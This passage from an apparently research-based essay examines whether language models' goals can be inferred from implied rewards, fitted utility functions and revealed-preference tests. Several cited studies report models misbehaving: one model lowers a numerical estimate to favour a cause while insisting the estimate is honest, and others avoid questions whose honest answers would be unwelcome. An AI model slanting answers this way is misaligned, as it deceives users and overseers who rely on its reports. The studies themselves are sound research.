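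p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it depends on the prompt but not on the answer. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(p(y) / q(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β ln Z minus β times the average of ln(π(y) / p(y)). That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and p are identical, so no policy can do better than p.

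Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If the first answer's reward is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than the second's, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Working backward from these probabilities, we get implied rewards of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, which also differ by 1.39.

If the model stays the same but the reference probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the implied rewards become ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 and ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. The second answer then has the higher reward, although the model still gives the first one four times as often. If the reference is the model itself, both rewards are zero. The implied reward is therefore defined only for a pair of models.

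Both references could come from the same model's history. Suppose the model gave the two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 at the start, 0.9 and 0.1 after a first round of training, and 0.8 and 0.2 after a second. The two rounds together favored the first answer, but the second round alone favored the second answer.

The choice of reference model can make the same model look alarming or reassuring. If a model insults one user in a hundred, its implied reward favors courtesy when the reference model insults one in ten, but favors insults when the reference model insults one in a thousand.

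Once the reference and β are fixed, the reward is unique except for a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning constrains the reward much less, because a reward of zero fits any policy, while here it fits only a copy of the reference. The extra precision comes from assuming that the model is the exact optimum for this particular penalty. Because the constants may differ, implied rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

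### Why the identity is useful for training

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the identity to simplify how developers train models on human judgments. Developers usually first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high rewards.

Computing Z directly is impractical because it requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers. But in the standard model of human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z cancels when we subtract. The language model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 then predicts that people prefer the first answer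 80% of the time if the reference probabilities are equal, and about 31% of the time if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model's own weights until these predictions match what people chose. In a test on summarizing forum posts, this method's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual method.

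The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The phrase is partly apt for a model trained this way, because training shaped the ratio of probabilities to fit human choices. But the model doesn't calculate that ratio when it answers. If the developers delete the reference model after training, the trained model will give the same answers as before, even though nobody can calculate its implied reward any longer. The network might still contain something that works like a reward, but the identity is no evidence of this, because it would hold whatever the network contained.

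In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which were built separately. They calculated what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came almost last, just above a piece of formatting. The reward doesn't describe any training that took place, since nobody made Llama by training Gemma on a reward for freedom.

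The implied reward function still shows how models differ. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes, and reward models that developers had built on the two families differed in a similar way. To get usable scores, though, Christian and colleagues had to weight each token's score by its average probability under the two models. Without the weighting, a nonsense token can get an extreme score. If one model gives it a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.8, although both models will almost never print it.

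Answer length also distorts the implied reward. *LaSeR* (2025) compares a reasoning model with a base model on 32 attempts at one competition mathematics problem, and the implied reward rises with the length of the attempt. This is expected, because the tokens a model picks are on average more probable under that model than under the reference, so each adds a little to the total on average. Wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones, so a high implied reward is not a reliable sign of good reasoning. Treating the implied reward as the model's goal would also mean concluding that the model has a goal of writing long answers.

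### Two reward models from the same data

An implied reward might still be a good guide to new cases when training has fitted it to human choices. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by training two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The implicit kind uses the formula above. The explicit kind scores an answer with a learned weighted sum of the numbers the network computes internally after reading the prompt and the answer.

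The experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 comparisons between chat answers. Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. The table shows how often the reward models picked the better answer in new pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
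| The same answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics, first set | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, second set | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Computer code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat answers, regardless of how the answers were worded, while the implicit models did better on code and on one of the mathematics sets. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored about 97% on new pairs from the same collection. On a different collection of mathematics answers, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%.

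Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over answers that disagree, which ended in "no" or "never". They then tested the models on new wordings, in which agreeing answers ended in "certainly" or "absolutely" and disagreeing answers ended in "not really" or "nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

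A score that low means training pushed the new wordings in the wrong direction. Suppose a model at first completes an agreeing sentence with "yes" 40% of the time and "certainly" 20% of the time. Training raises "yes" to 80%, and if the other words' probabilities shrink in proportion, "certainly" drops to about 7%. With β = 1, its implied reward is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. In a disagreeing sentence, training lowers "no" from 40% to 10%, and "nope" rises from 20% to 30%, for an implied reward of about 0.41. The implied reward is now higher for "nope" than for "certainly". An explicit reward model can avoid this because the network's internal numbers tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

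The proof for this explanation covers only one-token answers and a network whose internal representations stay fixed, but the experiments had neither restriction. Razin and colleagues also tested whether the reference model caused the gap, and the gap remained when they left it out of the formula. They can't fully explain why the implicit models did better on code.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one correct route and one incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model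 picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. When they had the same language model write a route for each of the 1,200 networks, none was correct.

The formula allows this because it contains only the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a million to one in 100,000 and leaves the probabilities of wrong routes unchanged, the correct route's implied reward is 2.3 higher than theirs with β = 1. The implied reward then ranks the correct route above every wrong one, but the model still almost never writes it. A forecast that the model will produce Hamiltonian cycles because its implied reward favors them would have been wrong every time. The identity also doesn't support the claim that the model wants the cycles but lacks the ability to find them, because it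 describes the model's behavior as already optimal, given a heavy penalty for departing from the reference model.

### Reconstructing the reward of a trained model

Researchers have also tried to recover the rewards behind trained language models from samples of their answers. The identity is better justified in this case, because the researchers usually know that the model was trained on a reward, and from which starting point.

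In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic outputs above toxic ones. The recovered reward functions classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The method learned from examples already sorted by toxicity, so it did not have to discover that toxicity was the relevant difference.

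One run of the search produced 60 reward models, one after each pass through the training procedure. Eight of them were about equally good at classifying comments but assigned quite different rewards. Some mainly punished toxic comments, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their purpose. That makes sense for training another model, but it doesn't show which version the first model learned, if it learned any of them.

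Better prediction doesn't necessarily bring the recovered reward closer to the true one. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. The version that classified answers best had a higher F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, than the corresponding standard method (0.80 against 0.76), but it was also further from the true reward after adjusting for zero point and unit (0.82 against 0.71). The paper's results contradict its discussion, which attributes the smallest distance to this kind of version. Versions that used the true toxicity labels to find the errors did get closer to the true reward, but an auditor with such labels would already know what to look for.

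Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, make the ambiguity explicit with a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards. The distribution narrows as more pairs of answers come in, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts on which the recovered reward is unreliable. This improves on a single confident estimate. They present the method as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", but it can't do that, because it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. The distribution can become very narrow even if the right reward isn't among them.

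Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced the closest reconstruction so far, in *IR³*. They trained a separate network to tell a trained model's answer apart from four answers by the model it started from, which amounts to estimating the ratio in the identity. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the original on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of cases. They then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to the original models' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy and say that their method doesn't need the exact one.

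These experiments show that researchers can infer something about a reward from a model's answers when they know the starting point and training used a single reward. Commercial models usually go through several rounds of training with different rewards, and outsiders often can't get the versions in between. If β stays the same throughout, the implied rewards of successive rounds add up, so comparing the first and last versions gives only the total. In the example that went from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.8, the total would hide that the last round favored the second answer.

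Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward function would show only what training rewarded, which can differ from what the model learned to do. The video-game agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right.

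## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

A more direct way to study what a language model values is to ask it many times which of two outcomes it prefers, then look for numbers that fit its answers. This requires no reference model and no knowledge of the model's training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that AI systems already have value systems of their own. Any behavior fits some utility function over whole histories, but a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may not fit any utility function, so a good fit is a discovery about the model. It is less clear what we can learn from the fitted numbers about how the model acts when nobody is asking it to choose between outcomes.

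### Fitting a scale to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used a list of 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed the model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, with the pair in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model chooses one over the other.

They then give each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They treat the language model as if it drew a number from each of the two curves and chose the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

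Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 0, a gift of money has a mean of 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The language model should choose the money 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time.

With 500 outcomes, the fit has only 1,000 numbers to account for choices between 124,750 possible pairs. Like any numerical ranking, it also can't reproduce a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest language models, cycles appeared in less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for an agent that tossed a coin once for every pair.

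The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between a model's score and the error of its fitted utilities was −0.77. They also asked about gambles, such as a 50% chance of winning $100. In more capable models, a gamble's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

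Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI preferences come from coherent value systems and that utility maximization shapes AI outputs. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues derive these exchange rates by fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(0.5/a), which is 1.6 lives for one when a = 1 and 148 for one when a = 0.1. When utility rises slowly with the number of lives, even a slight preference for one country therefore produces an extreme exchange rate. One of the published rates, for the well-being of particular individuals, is 6.4 × 10^21. The exchange rate is a poor measure of how strong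 a bias is, though the bias may be real.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that preferences become more complete with scale, but they measure how decisively a model answers. Because the prompt forces an answer, the experiment can't detect the preferential gaps that matter for Thornley's shutdown proposal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that forced binary choices mix genuine preferences with other influences.

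### What a finite set of choices can refute

Economists have long had an exact test of whether a finite record of a shopper's purchases, with prices, fits utility maximization. If the shopper bought bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase directly reveals a preference for x over y. Such preferences can form a chain, with x preferred to y and y preferred to z.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through such a chain, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the shopper bought y. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the amount of each good, under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

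Two purchases are enough to violate GARP. In the first week, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and a shopper spends $5 on two apples and one banana. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends $5 on one apple and two bananas. At the first week's prices, the second bundle would have cost only $4, leaving a dollar for another banana. If more fruit is better, the first bundle must therefore have a higher utility than the second. But at the second week's prices, the first bundle would have cost only $4, so the second must also have a higher utility than the first, and no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

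This refutation relies on two restrictions on the utility function. It must favor having more, since otherwise a utility of zero for everything would fit the shopper's choices. It must also depend only on the fruit and not on the week, since otherwise the shopper could avoid the contradiction as Maurice did.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such theorems to test AI systems and train them to be more consistent. A tester could give a model many shopping budgets and check whether its purchases are consistent, without knowing the right answers. The axiom is necessary and sufficient, so if a model passes, no further test of the same purchases could show that it isn't maximizing some utility function. A standard index measures how badly a model fails. It is 1 when choices are consistent and 0.8 for the shopper above, because each week the other bundle would have cost 80%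 of what the shopper spent. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than human subjects in similar experiments, although it had only two goods to choose from and relatively few budgets.

Passing Afriat's test is evidence that a model's choices are orderly, but Andrews stresses that coherence doesn't restrict which objective the model pursues. A purchasing agent that always buys as much poison as it can afford passes as easily as one that buys food, so passing isn't evidence that the choices are good. Nor is it evidence that one particular utility function will predict them, since many utility functions fit the same finite record and can imply different next purchases.

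Some representations of a language model's choices are guaranteed to exist. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the usual rule for picking the next token is equivalent to adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. But the proof applies to any network that turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence of stable preferences. Stable preferences require the scores to stay the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

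Buchanan and Foster tested this by having 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked investments transitively, or very nearly so, and all were averse to risk. But listing an option in a different position could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third investment clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. These effects mattered most when the model was close to indifferent.

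*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found that they comply more when they reason before answering. One small model, Qwen3-4B, followed expected value closely in simple gambles when it reasoned. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $5. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, although its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. So no single utility function over these gambles fits its choices under both prompts.

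Choices under uncertainty also depend on beliefs. If a model recommends treating a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, it is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then find the weights on each kind of error that best explain the decisions. This removes some of the ambiguity between beliefs and goals, but only if the model acts on the probabilities it reports. If it reports 20% at its threshold for treatment but acts as if the chance were 10%, it is acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad, not four. Andrews describes earlier work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

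### One ordering, several or none

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a single ranking with some noise is the right description of a model's preferences. They had seven models compare jokes, victims in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma, a runaway car must kill one of two people. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

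A group can produce such a cycle even if every member is consistent, as Bales's example of the company board showed. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model, trained on text by millions of people, may answer from different orderings on different occasions. Mixtures of several orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But it was also 4.9 for one model's comparisons of city populations, which have correct answers. Extra orderings may therefore reflect gaps in the model's knowledge as well as competing values.

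Chawla and colleagues' statistical test rejects a single ordering in nearly every case, but it assumes that every option has the same kind of noise. Under that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as B does. This rule can fail in Mazeika and colleagues' fit, which lets each outcome have its own amount of noise. For example, if A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and almost no noise, B beats C almost every time but A beats C only 84% of the time. An outright cycle, like the one with the athlete, counts against both models.

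Averaging can also create an ordering that no individual set of answers contains. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking agreed with the model's majority choice on every pair. Only 8 sets met the stricter requirement that the model follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the way a ranking failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

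When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models had transitive rankings, with the same violations at the top and bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A similar problem could affect Mazeika and colleagues' method, which also averages over both orders of the options. A model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent, because each option wins half the time. Averaging is a sensible way to cancel a position bias, but it can hide how much a single answer depends on order.

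Wasson and colleagues also checked whether a mixture of orderings could explain the choices, and it could in only 13 of the 60 sets. This result and Chawla and colleagues' can both hold because the tests differ. Suppose a model prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. Its majority choices form a consistent ranking, but no mixture of orderings fits all three rates. To match the first two, at least 80% of the orderings must put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Wasson and colleagues required choices to meet conditions of this kind, while Chawla and colleagues asked which description predicts better and allowed for some random guessing. A mixture can therefore predict choices better than a single ordering does and still fail Wasson and colleagues' test.

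### Better versions of the same outcome

A ranking of existing outcomes should help predict choices about new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test preferences over outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might vary how many endangered species a program saves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and 100 remained after human checks and an audit by GPT-5.5.

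The models compared each version with 30 outcomes from outside its ladder, 20 times each. A model's choices are monotonic for a given ladder and outside outcome if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. On average over 16 model configurations, choices were monotonic in 59.5% of cases. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about which version was better can't explain the non-monotonic choices.

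A model fails the test for a reversal as small as choosing the fourth version in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in 9. But it passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions, even if it ignores the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's choices hardly changed from one version to the next, so part of its high score may reflect this lack of change. A reversal need not contradict a model's preferences if the model has a preferential gap and answers arbitrarily because the prompt requires an answer. The reversal still makes a single fitted utility function worse at predicting the model's next choice.

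Ajayi and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' choices despite the reversals. They predicted held-out choices from a version's position on its ladder and the outcome it was compared with. Their predictions had a 91.8% probability of ranking a randomly selected trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome above one in which it did not, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the ladder positions. The models therefore respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to avoid reversals.

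Reasoning usually helped, as the share of monotonic cases shows:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GLM-4.5 is an exception, and the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the Mini version with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that coherence emerges with scale. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose, and found that cycles were rarer in the more capable models.

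These results are compatible. Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. counted cycles in models that ranged from weak to very capable. Ajayi et al. looked for smaller inconsistencies, and their clearest evidence about size comes from three recent models in one family. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Greater capability probably removes many crude contradictions, but the most capable model in a family isn't necessarily the most consistent. The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes could explain this pattern, but so could several other things, such as more capable models misreading fewer questions.

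### A different kind of incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense, to mean the share of a model's error that is random rather than systematic. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it systematic, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is random and its incoherence is 1.

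A model can be incoherent in this sense and still have transitive preferences, for example if it always prefers the right answer but makes random arithmetic errors. Conversely, a model that always gives the same cyclic answers has intransitive preferences, even though its answers don't vary.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming and on science and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their error. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the same pattern appeared among repeated attempts at one question. In the Qwen3 family, the random share fell with model size on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced the random share somewhat, as did combining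 several attempts.

These results don't contradict the finding that reasoning makes preferences more orderly, because they concern errors on tasks with a target, not choices between outcomes. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This prediction goes further than the results, because the random share of error can rise while both kinds of error fall. If the systematic part falls from 10 to 1 and the random part from 10 to 4, the random share rises from 50% to 80%. Rare systematic errors can also be dangerous, since a capable system with a wrong goal might act on it only when the stakes are high.

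### Working for a preferred outcome

If a fitted utility function describes what a model wants, we might expect the model to work harder for outcomes it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with four groups of outcomes. Three groups involved saving some number of lives, from different religions, animal species or countries, and the fourth consisted of government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and group.

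Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompts said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. In one version of each prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the resulting 8,400 pairs of work without seeing the prompts. The win rates exclude ties.

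Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The table shows how often the judges preferred work written under the first condition named in each row.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
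| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit is probably small. A direct instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognize it.

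The results don't fit the idea that the models were maximizing the fitted utilities, provided that the models believed the competition was real and connected the quality of their work with the prize. Both outcomes were often good, such as saving lives in one country or another. If a model has no reason to limit its effort, it should do its best for either outcome, and the work would be equally good. But then telling it to try harder shouldn't help, and it did. If a model does have a reason to limit its effort, it should work harder for the outcome it prefers, which the models didn't do.

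That proviso limits the conclusion, because a model may treat the sponsor as a detail in a writing exercise, just as a person may answer a survey about foreign aid and then ignore the subject at work. Such details can matter, since models did worse work for harmful causes, which they had probably learned to avoid. But that may be a trained reaction to harmful requests rather than an effect of the ranking. The experiment is good evidence that a coherent ranking doesn't by itself act as an incentive in ordinary writing tasks. It doesn't show that the models have no goals, or that their preferences have no effect on other kinds of decisions.

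Preferences can also shift between a questionnaire and a game. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questionnaire choices than in strategic games. A forecast of their play based on the questionnaire would have overestimated their generosity.

### Where preferences do predict behavior

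Fitted preferences are much better at predicting what a model will recommend. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models compare 72 entities in pairs and rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from the models' stated preferences.

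Some agreement is unsurprising, because asking which entity a model prefers is similar to asking which one deserves a donation. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions. The refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

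The models' preferences had little consistent effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In their revised summary, Slama and colleagues report that the differences in favor of preferred entities were under 1 percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks that required several steps. This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result, although the tasks and scoring methods differed.

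Wang and colleagues inferred models' preferences from their choices between tasks, which the models then had to start. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the short one when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimated that models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one with no unwelcome answer.

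In another test, Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then made up questions that called for similar text. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to every category of question that people had asked. What a model writes freely therefore helps predict which questions it will choose later. But the models may simply be choosing the text they are already most likely to produce. If so, the prediction would still work, but it wouldn't justify calling the preference a desire for leisure.

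Models' values can affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted toward the good cause. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest.

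Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. The researchers don't claim that a model pursues such values in every context. In some of their tests, they inferred the values from the same behavior that the values were meant to explain. The leisure test avoids this circularity because the models stated their preferences separately.

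The difference between these results and Zhou and Ackerman's may lie in how much control the model has over the outcome. The giraffe estimate decides which cause gets the money, and a donation recommendation names the recipient. A better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition, and the model would have to connect that chance with its effort throughout the piece. One exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation less well. Models given the task of completing a money transfer put more effort into it if they favored the recipient.

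## Universal approximation and what training finds

Other arguments start from the network instead of its choices. A large enough neural network can compute almost any function, so some settings of its weights would make it a deceptive planner and others would make it a reliable assistant. A simple case of the theorem behind this claim is easy to prove, and the proof shows why we can infer so little from the theorem about what training will produce.

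### Building a function out of steps

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published one of the best-known universal approximation theorems in 1989. The version in Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* concerns networks with one hidden layer, which is a row of units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

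If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous target function there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within any chosen error tolerance above zero over any bounded range of inputs. The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units. Polynomial activations fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the output. If every unit squares its weighted sum, for example, the output is at most quadratic however many units there are, and no quadratic can closely follow a curve with many peaks.

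Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, proves a version of the theorem for a single input between 0 and 1, using hidden units that output 1 when the input is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target is the square of the input and we want an error of at most 0.1. The target's slope never exceeds 2, so the target changes by at most 0.1 over a distance of 0.05. We therefore use 20 units, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Each unit's output weight is the amount the target has risen since the previous threshold, which is 0.0025 for the unit at 0.05 and 0.0075 for the unit at 0.10.

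At an input of 0.97, all 20 units are on, and their rises add up to 0.9025, the target's value at the last threshold, while the true square is 0.9409. The error is always at most 0.1, because the input is never more than 0.05 past the last threshold it reached. In general, keeping the error within ε for a target with a slope of at most M requires M/ε units, rounded up, so an error of at most 0.01 would take 200 units here.

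The number of boxes grows very fast with the number of inputs. With two inputs, 20 intervals per side give 400 boxes, and the network needs a value for each. Ten inputs give about 10 trillion boxes, and a small grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, gives about 10^1020. Sutherland notes that exponential growth is unavoidable if the network must be able to approximate every continuous function. Practical networks need far fewer units because the functions people care about are much more orderly than arbitrary continuous functions.

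### Other things that can approximate anything

The network in the proof is a lookup table with 20 entries, and no part of it squares a number. Many other families of functions are universal in the same sense, including polynomials, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885. Sutherland points out that some neural network and some enormous decision tree both closely approximate how a very smart human would respond to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, but people don't seem to worry that decision trees will scheme.

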